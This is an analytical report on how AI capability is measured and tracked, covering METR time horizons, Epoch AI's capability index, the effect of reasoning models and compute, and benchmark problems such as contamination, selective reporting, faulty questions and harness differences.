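Some important work has no answer that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks in the November update. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues still found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks.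 Such tasks need human judges, so testing many models takes longer and the results depend partly on who is judging.

### How reliable are the horizons?

Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than they affect the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) repeated METR's analysis without treating the human times as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two engineers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's average leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%.

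The doubling time is more stable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its fastest engineers, the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and later models' horizons would be too low. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data.

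Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to 26 models in place of the straight line in METR's formula, which assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Difficulty rose almost as METR assumed over most of the range but hardly changed for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 would therefore be much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the straight line did, mostly for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

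This matters mainly for the older part of the trend, since the best models' horizons had passed 30 minutes by early 2025. But nobody knows whether the relationship remains a straight line beyond the current tasks. If tasks of 30 to 100 hours are about equally hard for an AI, horizons could jump across that range with little improvement in the models.

Outside software, the time a task takes a person may also be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas including self-driving and computer use, with less detailed data. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found that human time was only weakly related to AI success in understanding video, and a later study by Mertens and others found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. This weak relationship makes a time horizon hard to interpret in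 such areas.

### Comparing the two measures

The ECI and the time horizon both estimate ability by fitting a curve to test results, and both draw on item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare students who answered different questions. The ECI covers more kinds of ability than METR's main time-horizon trend, which covers mostly software tasks. But the ECI's units have no meaning outside the index, while time horizons have a unit that anyone can understand.

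Ho and colleagues tested how well one predicts the other. They used about 60% of the models that METR had also measured to fit a straight line between stitched capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, and kept the other 40% to check it. The line had an R² of 0.85:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5. The GPT-4 figure is close to the four minutes that Nguyen and Fithian report from METR's data.

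Most individual benchmarks predicted the horizon less well than the combined score did. GPQA Diamond had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a measured horizon, and a high value is easy to get by chance with so few. SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, had a negative R², meaning that predicting the average horizon for every model would have been more accurate. This is surprising for a coding test, and suggests that a combined score can predict performance on software tasks better than a single benchmark that looks more relevant.

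The paper's main text equates growth of 0.55 units a year with a doubling of the horizon about every five months, but a footnote gives about four. The paper's formula supports the footnote, because it implies that the horizon grows by a factor of e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, in a year, which is a doubling every 4.1 months. Five months would match growth of 0.45 units a year, the bottom of the uncertainty interval.

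The predicted horizon grows exponentially with capability, so an extra 0.1 units, or about 2.4 ECI points, lengthens it by 45%. For October 2028, the paper forecasts a capability of 4.4 and a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The published formula gives about 1,900 hours for a capability of 4.4, or 48 working weeks of 40 hours, so even the central forecast depends heavily on rounding and on how one counts a week.

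The formula still works reasonably well for newer models. Claude Fable 5's ECI of 162.5 converts to a capability of about 3.17 in the original units, for which the formula predicts a horizon of 21 hours, with a range of 13 to 35 hours from the ECI's uncertainty alone. METR's best measured horizon, from a few months later, is 27 hours, which is within that range. ECI growth of 14 points a year implies that the horizon doubles about every 3.8 months, close to METR's 3.6. The conversion is approximate because Epoch AI has added models and benchmarks since 2025, but the agreement makes it less likely that either trend is just a product of one group's choice of tests.

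Nguyen and Fithian's analysis gave each model an ability score as well as a time horizon. After a change of scale, the ability scores were almost identical to the horizons from METR's approach. They were closer to METR's horizons than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general skill at its software tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate.

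### Is capability a single number?

The stitching formula assigns each model a single capability value, C, for all subjects. Two models with the same C should therefore get the same score on any benchmark, whether it tests programming or geography. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false and adopted it for simplicity. The formula's usefulness depends on how large the resulting errors are.

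The formula accounted for 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The differences between models' actual and predicted scores, called residuals, varied by developer in ways that suggest they were not only noise. Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on tasks that involve images.

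They also cite a 2025 analysis in which Burnham looked for the main patterns in nearly the same data. The largest was general capability, much as Ruan and colleagues had found with base models. The second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

Because models specialise, the ECI depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes. If it added several coding tests, Claude models would probably rise in the ranking without having changed. Splitting a benchmark in half would roughly double its influence, because the method uses each benchmark's average score and ignores how many questions it has. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

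*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tested the single-number assumption directly, using individual answers from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. It compared several possible structures, three of which appear below. RMSEA measures how badly a structure reproduces the correlations between answers, so lower is better. AUC is calculated on answers that were not used to fit the structure. It is the chance that the structure gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

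| Assumed structure | RMSEA | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general ability plus a specific one for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A structure with a single ability explained the correlations fairly well but predicted individual answers less accurately. A structure with unrelated abilities predicted them more accurately but could not explain why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. A structure that combined a general ability with specific ones did best on both measures. Every structure left some correlation between questions unexplained, perhaps because some questions are nearly redundant.

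The general ability was also much more consistently related to model size than raw scores were. On a scale where 1 means that the relationship is the same across different benchmarks, designs and contributors, Hardy and colleagues calculated 0.97 for the general ability and 0.53 for raw scores. This supports using a combined score to track growth over several years, when general capability changes a great deal. It gives less support to comparing two leading models a few points apart, since specialisation could easily account for the difference. The leaderboard also consists of openly available models, many of them variants of the same few base models, so specific abilities may matter more or less among the closed models at the frontier.

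## Did reasoning models loosen the link between training compute and capability?

Reasoning models greatly weakened the link between pre-training compute and benchmark scores. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7 on the ECI. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released two months later and called its largest chat model yet, scored only 137.6. The best ECI scores have since risen more than twice as fast as they did before reasoning models, while growth in the largest known training runs has slowed.

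Compute may still drive progress through uses that pre-training figures leave out, or better methods may now matter more. Evidence supports both explanations, but developers do not publish the figures needed to determine how much each contributes.

### Where the extra compute goes

Developers of reasoning models use much more compute for reinforcement learning after pre-training. For a mathematics problem, the model writes many solutions, a program checks the final answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. The model learns less per FLOP than in pre-training, because an attempt thousands of tokens long may yield only one verdict, right or wrong, while pre-training corrects the model at every token.

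Scaling up reinforcement learning took little extra compute at first, because developers had been using so little reinforcement learning. A developer might start with 99 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for reinforcement learning, then increase the amount for reinforcement learning to 10, 100 and finally 1,000 units.

| Reinforcement learning | Pre-training | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
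| 1 | 99 | 100 | – |
| 10 | 99 | 109 | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 99 | 199 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 99 | 1,099 | 5.5 times |

If each step improves scores by a similar amount, the first gain takes almost no extra training compute, while the third requires a training run 5.5 times as large. On a chart of total training compute, capability would seem to rise faster than compute at first and then track it again.

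Long reasoning at inference also takes compute. At about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 10^14 FLOP for a 500-token answer and about 10^16 for an answer that follows 50,000 tokens of reasoning. Some systems generate several answers in parallel and select one.

### One model, many scores

When OpenAI introduced o1, it published a chart of the model's accuracy on the AIME against inference compute. With compute on a logarithmic axis, the points lie close to a straight line. Using 100 times as much compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, or about 30 points for each tenfold increase. At that slope the line would pass 100% before the next tenfold increase, so the points probably come from the steep middle of a sigmoid.

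OpenAI's matching chart for reinforcement learning had about half the slope. At 15 points per tenfold increase, the same 60-point rise would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. However, a developer pays for reinforcement learning once, while long reasoning costs money on every question.

ECI scores depend on the inference budget too. Epoch AI's data list o1 and GPT-5 at a "high" reasoning setting, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a 64,000-token reasoning budget. OpenAI's Pro versions use more compute on each answer than the standard versions, so comparing the two gives some idea of what a larger budget adds.

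| Model | Standard version | Pro version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April and June 2025) | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 (August and October 2025) | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

The difference between the Pro and standard versions has grown, although the uncertainty intervals of each pair overlap. All five Pro versions set records, so they affect the measured trend. The record rose by 15.6 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5.5 Pro, or by 13.7 points a year if the comparison ends with the standard GPT-5.5. The Pro versions therefore explain little of the recent progress, though developers may have raised the budgets of the standard versions too.

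Top scores can take a lot of inference. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led another combined index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, with a score of 65. The model generated 275 million tokens during the tests, almost four times the median for competing systems, and averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. A buyer who can't spend that much time and money on each task may not get the performance that the score implies.

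Newer models can also score higher in less time. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the new model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Time is only a rough guide to compute, because faster chips shorten a task without reducing the number of operations.

### GPT-4.5 against o1 and GPT-5

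Noise in the ECI is unlikely to explain why o1 scored higher than GPT-4.5, because Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the two models don't overlap (140.9–143.7 for o1 and 134.9–139.4 for GPT-4.5). GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150, more than 12 points above GPT-4.5.

OpenAI has not published the training compute of any of these models. At OpenAI's old rate of scaling, GPT-4.5 would have used about ten times as much as GPT-4. Bengio and colleagues judged that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much less. One plausible reason for the decrease is that reinforcement learning runs were still small, so extra spending on them raised scores more than the same spending on pre-training.

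Ho and colleagues' estimate of the effect of training compute, converted to the ECI's scale, is about 9 points for each tenfold increase, with a range of 5 to 12 across the three model families they used. At 9 points, GPT-4.5 would have needed about 3.5 times its actual training compute to match o1, and about 22 times to match GPT-5.

Pairs of models that share a base model are a cleaner comparison, because both versions had the same pre-training.

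| Base model | Version without long reasoning | Reasoning version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | 139.7 (DeepSeek-R1) | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 versions | 139.0 | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 135.2 | 136.2 | 1.0 |

The first two differences each correspond to roughly a four- or fivefold increase in training compute on the same conversion. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained only a little, so reasoning training did not always help that much, at least in early attempts.

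Some of the improvement does not require long reasoning at inference. In March 2025 DeepSeek released an update of V3 with the same base model but new post-training. It scored 137.1, 4 points above the original and more than halfway to R1. The intervals around these scores are several points wide, so the exact fraction is very uncertain.

Public information about reinforcement learning has not improved much since then. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but gives no compute figure for any of them. So outsiders cannot tell whether reinforcement learning accounts for a tenth of the newest models' training compute or most of it.

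### Testing for an acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested whether progress had sped up on four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of mathematics tests, including MATH Level 5 and FrontierMath
- an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves to the scores. In the formulas, t is the number of years since the first observation.

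| Curve | Formula | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A possible jump and a new rate |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet | At most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Acceleration that depends on p |
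| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Growth in proportion to the curve's height above a |
| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t) | Infinite at t₀ |

The researchers judged the curves by how well they predicted scores outside the fit. For the ECI, they used expanding-window cross-validation. They first fitted each curve to models released by June 2024 and compared its predictions with later scores, then added the next model and repeated the process. They chose in advance to judge the curves mainly on errors over the six months after each fit.

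More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. The researchers therefore repeated the test with four versions of the data, including one that filled in a value for every day between record-setting models. They also removed individual models, or short stretches of the daily data, to see whether a different curve would fit best. Their main conclusions held in all four versions.

Progress had accelerated on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across those three measures, fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But on any single measure, several accelerating curves predicted about as well, so the study could not establish a precise growth rate. The choice of curve matters mainly for forecasts,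 since separate straight lines imply steady progress from now on, while a hyperbola implies infinite capability on some date.

The researchers also had the benefit of hindsight when they split out reasoning models, because they knew in 2026 that these models had arrived and mattered. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to draw a second line for reasoning models.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. On that test, models have no outside tools and get only five attempts to submit working code. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

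Epoch AI warns that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both areas, and both suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much where checking is harder. However, WeirdML is also a programming test, so the subject alone does not determine whether a test shows the acceleration.

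Later scores fit this warning to some extent. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra has an overall ECI of 166, but scores 170 on the mathematics version of the index and 164 on the software version. Epoch AI puts all three on the same scale, so the model does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect of a model with an overall score of 170.

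### Did reasoning models cause the break?

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI previewed o1. It estimated that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until then and 15 points a year afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up less, by 40%, in October 2024.

The early date may come from the shape of the fitted curve. Two lines that have to meet can't reproduce a sudden jump. The second line has to start rising before the jump to pass near the scores on both sides, which moves the estimated break earlier.

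But models without long reasoning also improved faster in 2024. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, the record rose by 1.4 points. The record among non-reasoning models then rose by 10 points in less than eleven months, ending with GPT-4.5. That is about 11 points a year, much closer to the pace of reasoning models than to the earlier pace. The scores of these older models are uncertain by several points, so this only suggests that something other than long reasoning had already begun to speed up progress.

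The timing also differs between companies. In November 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the 2024 acceleration was really OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their pace of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. On this view, each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic began later. nostalgebraist describes a different explanation of Anthropic's acceleration as the prevailing one: that coding agents now help with AI development.

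Epoch AI's scores partly support this argument. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the second period ends instead at Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days before Fable 5, the rate is 16 points a year, so the size of Anthropic's acceleration on the public index depends heavily on one model. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 7.5 points more than its predecessor from four months earlier, so reasoning brought an early jump even if the faster trend came later.

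### Fourteen points a year against six

In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted new trend lines to the ECI, using only models that set a record for their type. Scores rose by 6 points a year across the ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and by 14 points a year across the thirteen reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. When OpenAI released o1-mini, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

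Starting the trend at GPT-4 probably exaggerates the contrast, because GPT-4 was far ahead of most models of its time and a trend that starts from an unusually high score looks flatter. The earlier Epoch AI analysis, which used data from December 2021 onward, found the smaller change from 8 points to 15. Epoch AI also simplified the classification by counting every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, although some answer without long reasoning.

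Extending the trend for reasoning models gives a forecast index score of 168.8 for a record-setting model on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 165.2 to 175.0. To calculate the interval, Epoch AI refitted the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and allowed for the usual scatter of models around it. The interval spans almost 10 points, or more than eight months of progress, so later releases would be unlikely to refute the forecast unless the pace changed a lot.

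Progress initially fell behind the trend line. At the start of September, Claude Fable 5 still held the record in Epoch AI's data with 162.5, while the trend had reached 165. GPT-6 Astra, which was not in the September data but was in use by October, then scored 166. The trend rose from about 165 to 167.5 over those two months, so the score was close to the forecast for any release date in that period.

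GPT-6 Astra's score and the forecast are on slightly different scales because Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds data. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, rose from 161.1 in the September figures to 162 in Lee's. A similar correction would put GPT-6 Astra at about 165, still well inside the interval for that date.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since moved to the top of the index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Their scores are a less direct test of the forecast because Epoch AI has also changed the statistical method behind the index, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains. GPT-6 Astra's 166 was already inside the forecast's interval for December, so a higher record on the same scale could prove the forecast wrong only by exceeding 175.

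The best score has clearly risen faster than the old non-reasoning trend. If it had kept rising at that rate after GPT-4.5, it would have reached only about 147 by December 2026, a score OpenAI's o3 already had in April 2025. Changes of a few points in the scale would not change this result.

### Uncounted compute or better methods?

If compute still drives progress as it did before, a chart of capability against total compute should show the old relationship. The total would include pre-training, reinforcement learning and the inference compute behind each answer. OpenAI's charts for o1 support this for one model, whose accuracy rose smoothly with both reinforcement learning and inference compute. Nobody outside the companies can draw such a chart for all frontier models, because developers do not publish how much of each kind of compute they use.

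The available figures suggest that uncounted training compute is not the whole explanation. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra is about twice as large. At 9 ECI points for each tenfold increase, that doubling would add about 3 points, but the models' scores differ by 27. Even if GPT-6 Astra had used ten times the reported amount, training compute would account for only about 12 of those points. The 9-point rate comes from models that predate this kind of training, so a FLOP of reinforcement learning could add much more than the rate implies, but that would be an improvement in methods.

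Better methods alone don't fully explain the gains either. Training a model to reason is a new method, and it improves the same base models without more pre-training. But much of its value comes from making it worthwhile to use more compute for reinforcement learning and for each answer. The switch from LSTMs to transformers also helped more as developers used more compute, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit for such changes between method and compute.

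A reasonable interpretation is that the new method caused the initial jump and that rapid scaling from a low base made the trend steeper. If so, progress should slow once reinforcement learning accounts for most of a training run, because each further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning will then require almost ten times as much total compute. GPT-6 Astra's score shows no slowdown by the autumn of 2026. Reinforcement learning may still be able to grow without adding much to total compute, or faster progress in other methods may have made up for the growing amount of compute it requires.

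## What do benchmark trends miss or overstate?

Benchmark scores can be too high because models have seen the questions, because developers publish their best results, or because the tests favour the kind of work that improves fastest. They can also be too low because a test has too few hard questions or because the tester did not elicit a model's full ability. Some of these errors move a whole trend line up or down without changing its slope, while others make progress look faster or slower than it is.

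### Contamination and training aimed at the test

A model that has trained on a benchmark's questions may simply remember the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI benchmarks, warns that this contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. Developers also tend to keep the methods that raise scores on popular tests, so over time their methods come to suit those tests. When researchers wrote new questions like those in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, models did significantly worse on them than on the originals.

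OpenAI made a similar comparison for GPT-6 Astra using ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Models might have been trained on text about the older vulnerabilities, so OpenAI built a second version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% | 21.5 points |
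| June–August 2026 version | 5.5% | 39.0% | 33.5 points |

Both models did far worse on the new version. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, since recent vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit. The improvement from Sol to Astra is larger on the new version because Astra had reached the maximum on the old one. The old version of ExploitBench correctly ranked Astra above Sol, but Astra's 100% score greatly overstated what it could do to current software.

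Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, looked for contamination across a whole capability scale. Like the ECI, the scale gives each model one number, which Zhu fitted to 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. Ten benchmarks, called anchors, have enough scores from both before and after July 2024 to link older models to newer ones. Two models of equal overall capability should score about the same on any anchor, regardless of release year. But on six of the nine anchors Zhu could test, equally capable models from different years scored differently. Contamination would produce that pattern, though models from different years also differ in other ways.

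Zhu then refitted the scale without the six suspect anchors. The models stayed in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.998), but the distances between them changed. Those distances matter because Zhu used the scale to estimate how fast the price of a given level of capability had fallen. With all ten anchors, the estimates ranged from 40% to 59% a year, depending on how Zhu allowed for errors in the capability scores. Without the six, they ranged from 29% to 32%. The method Zhu had chosen in advance gave the lowest figure in each range, and the difference between those two figures, 40% and 29%, could be due to chance.

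The ECI ranks models much as Zhu's scale does (a correlation of 0.93), and Zhu took the benchmark scores from Epoch AI's own collection, so the ECI may have the same weakness. Two indices can rank the same models highest and still give different estimates of how far the frontier moved in a year, although analysts often defend a capability index by showing that its rankings match another's.

Test organisers can stop a model from memorising the answers by keeping the questions secret. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that are easy for people but have been hard for AI systems, and its organisers report leading scores only on unpublished sets of puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). However, a developer can still train a model on similar puzzles.

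Another remedy is to test models on something new. Epoch AI had models play the video game Slay the Spire, which is nearly a decade old, and then its 2026 sequel, which models know less about. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, but top human players win an estimated 85% of games in the original and 95% in the sequel, so Astra was closer to them in the game it knew less about. Prior knowledge therefore can't be the main reason for its results. Zhang and colleagues' test on the 2025 AIME also found no clear sign of contamination, so the size of the problem seems to vary a lot between tests.

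### Who reports the scores

Developers choose which results to publish. In Zhu's data, 26% of the scores came from the model's own developer, 23% from Epoch AI's testing, and most of the rest from other leaderboards. The developers' share was 40% among the ten anchors, the benchmarks that do most to link old models to new ones.

Publishing the best of several honest results also lets chance raise the score, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues did not use the highest scores in their data. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, and chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best version will score about 3 points above the average, or about 5 points above it if the company tests a hundred versions. The first few attempts matter most, so a company that tests ten times as many versions as it did last year gains only about 2 points.

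OpenAI notes that each score in its GPT-6 Astra announcement is the highest at any effort setting, so scores on different tests may come from different settings. For several tests, the announcement compares Astra only with OpenAI's previous model. Selective reporting is a reason to prefer scores from independent testers, but not every company leaves out unfavorable results. OpenAI's announcement includes tests on which a competitor did better, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% and Astra scored 57.2%.

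### Faulty questions

Some benchmark questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. If the key is wrong on 4% of questions, a model that solves every problem correctly scores only 96%. A model that scores higher must have given some of the key's wrong answers, either by chance or because it had learned them.

Faulty questions distort benchmark scores much more near the top of the scale than in the middle. If 4% of questions are faulty and models get no credit for them, a model that can solve half the problems scores 48%, which lowers its log-odds by 0.08, while a model that can solve 98% scores 94%, a drop of 1.1. The trend line therefore flattens near the top even if models keep improving.

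*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats a question as suspicious if better models do worse on it. The researchers ranked six models by overall performance, asked each one every question 20 times, and flagged a question if the success rate fell from weaker to stronger models by more than chance would readily explain. They repeated this with three different sets of models. They flagged 48–58% of questions on GPQA, 27–32% on MMLU, and 4–8% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

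These figures are not error rates. The method can flag up to 5% of sound questions, so the result for MATH is close to what chance could produce. Astra's score of 96.0% on GPQA Diamond is also hard to reconcile with half of GPQA being wrong, although that subset may be cleaner than the rest. The models in the study were small, and tempting wrong options can make a better model do worse on a hard question. However, Hu and colleagues found real faults when they inspected flagged questions, and they present the flags as a guide to which questions people should check first.

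Checking a whole benchmark takes time and requires information that developers don't always publish. According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch AI announced verdicts on four benchmarks in October 2026, rating one as verified and three as flawed. It lacked the information to reach a verdict on four others.

### One model, two set-ups

A model's score also depends on the harness, the software through which it takes the test. The harness determines what the model can remember between steps and which tools it can use. It can matter a lot on ARC-AGI-3, the newest ARC test, which puts a model into unfamiliar games whose rules and goal it must work out by playing.

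In July 2026 OpenAI complained that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness understated its models' abilities. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed the record when it grew too long. In one game, no frontier model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's.

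The organisers later tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. In their standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

| Harness | Reasoning setting | Score | Cost of the test |
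|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Maximum | 62.7% | about $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | High | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Provider Adapter | None | 96.7% | – |

Changing the harness affected scores far more than changing the amount of reasoning. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness. If OpenAI's settings would have tripled Sol's score, Sol would have reached roughly 23%, against Astra's 99.9%. Astra scores much higher than Sol either way, but the reported comparison exaggerated the gap.

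Using the same harness for every model makes them easier to compare, but it isn't neutral if it removes something that one model relies on. A developer's own harness better shows what customers can get from the model, but a company may put more work into tuning its own model than a competitor's. Test setups also vary on benchmarks other than ARC-AGI-3. On a coding test called FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction about writing clean code, and the Claude scores it lists for a design test called BenchCAD come from a modified version.

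### Does a test measure the ability it is named after?

Even a benchmark with clean questions, honest reporting and a fair harness can measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It uses school word problems and counts exact matches with the right answer. A high score is good evidence that a model can solve such problems, but weaker evidence about reasoning in general, because the problems also require reading and arithmetic.

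Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They used a language model to narrow the list, and 29 experts then examined the remaining papers.

| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability to be measured | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
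| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Where papers did define the ability they tested, 47.8% of the definitions were contested. The choice of questions can also limit what a score means. The AIME exam doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues note that a model's AIME score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

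The review covers academic benchmarks, but many of the tests now used to measure frontier models come from companies or independent groups. When two experts read the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The percentages are therefore approximate, but small errors would not change the general finding that most benchmark authors had not checked their test against anything more realistic.

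A general capability score can be a poor guide to a particular skill. On five benchmarks with records of individual answers, Zhu estimated each model's ability from that benchmark alone and compared it with the model's place on the overall scale. The median correlation was 0.73, but for chess puzzles it was 0.10, so general capability barely predicted skill at chess puzzles.

### Tasks that a computer can mark

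Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matches with a stored answer, while only 13% used human ratings. Exact matching is common because a program can mark thousands of answers cheaply and consistently.

A program that checks benchmark answers can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, so tasks that a computer can check are easier both to benchmark and to train on. An index made mostly of such tasks may rise faster than general ability, even if every score in it is accurate.

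Suppose performance improves by 20 points a year on tasks that a program can check and by 8 points on tasks that need human judgement. If people's work is split equally between the two, average performance rises by 14 points a year. An index that is 80% checkable tasks rises by 17.6 points, which overstates the improvement by 3.6 points. Nobody can correct the ECI for this, because there is no long series of human-marked scores to compare it with.

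The available evidence is consistent with some bias of this kind. Hughes and Alexander tested models on 40 complete projects in *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (2026). They found that most recent models did well on the structured parts, although overall results varied considerably between models. Model rankings can also differ between subjects that are easy to mark. In Lee's figures, Claude Fable 5.1 is two points behind GPT-6 Astra overall but three points ahead in software engineering.

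Benchmarks are biased toward tasks that a program can mark, which probably makes the capability index rise too steeply, though the size of the effect is unknown. Automatic marking doesn't guarantee fast progress, since WeirdML is marked by a program and its scores showed no acceleration. METR's results also show progress on tasks that are hard to score.

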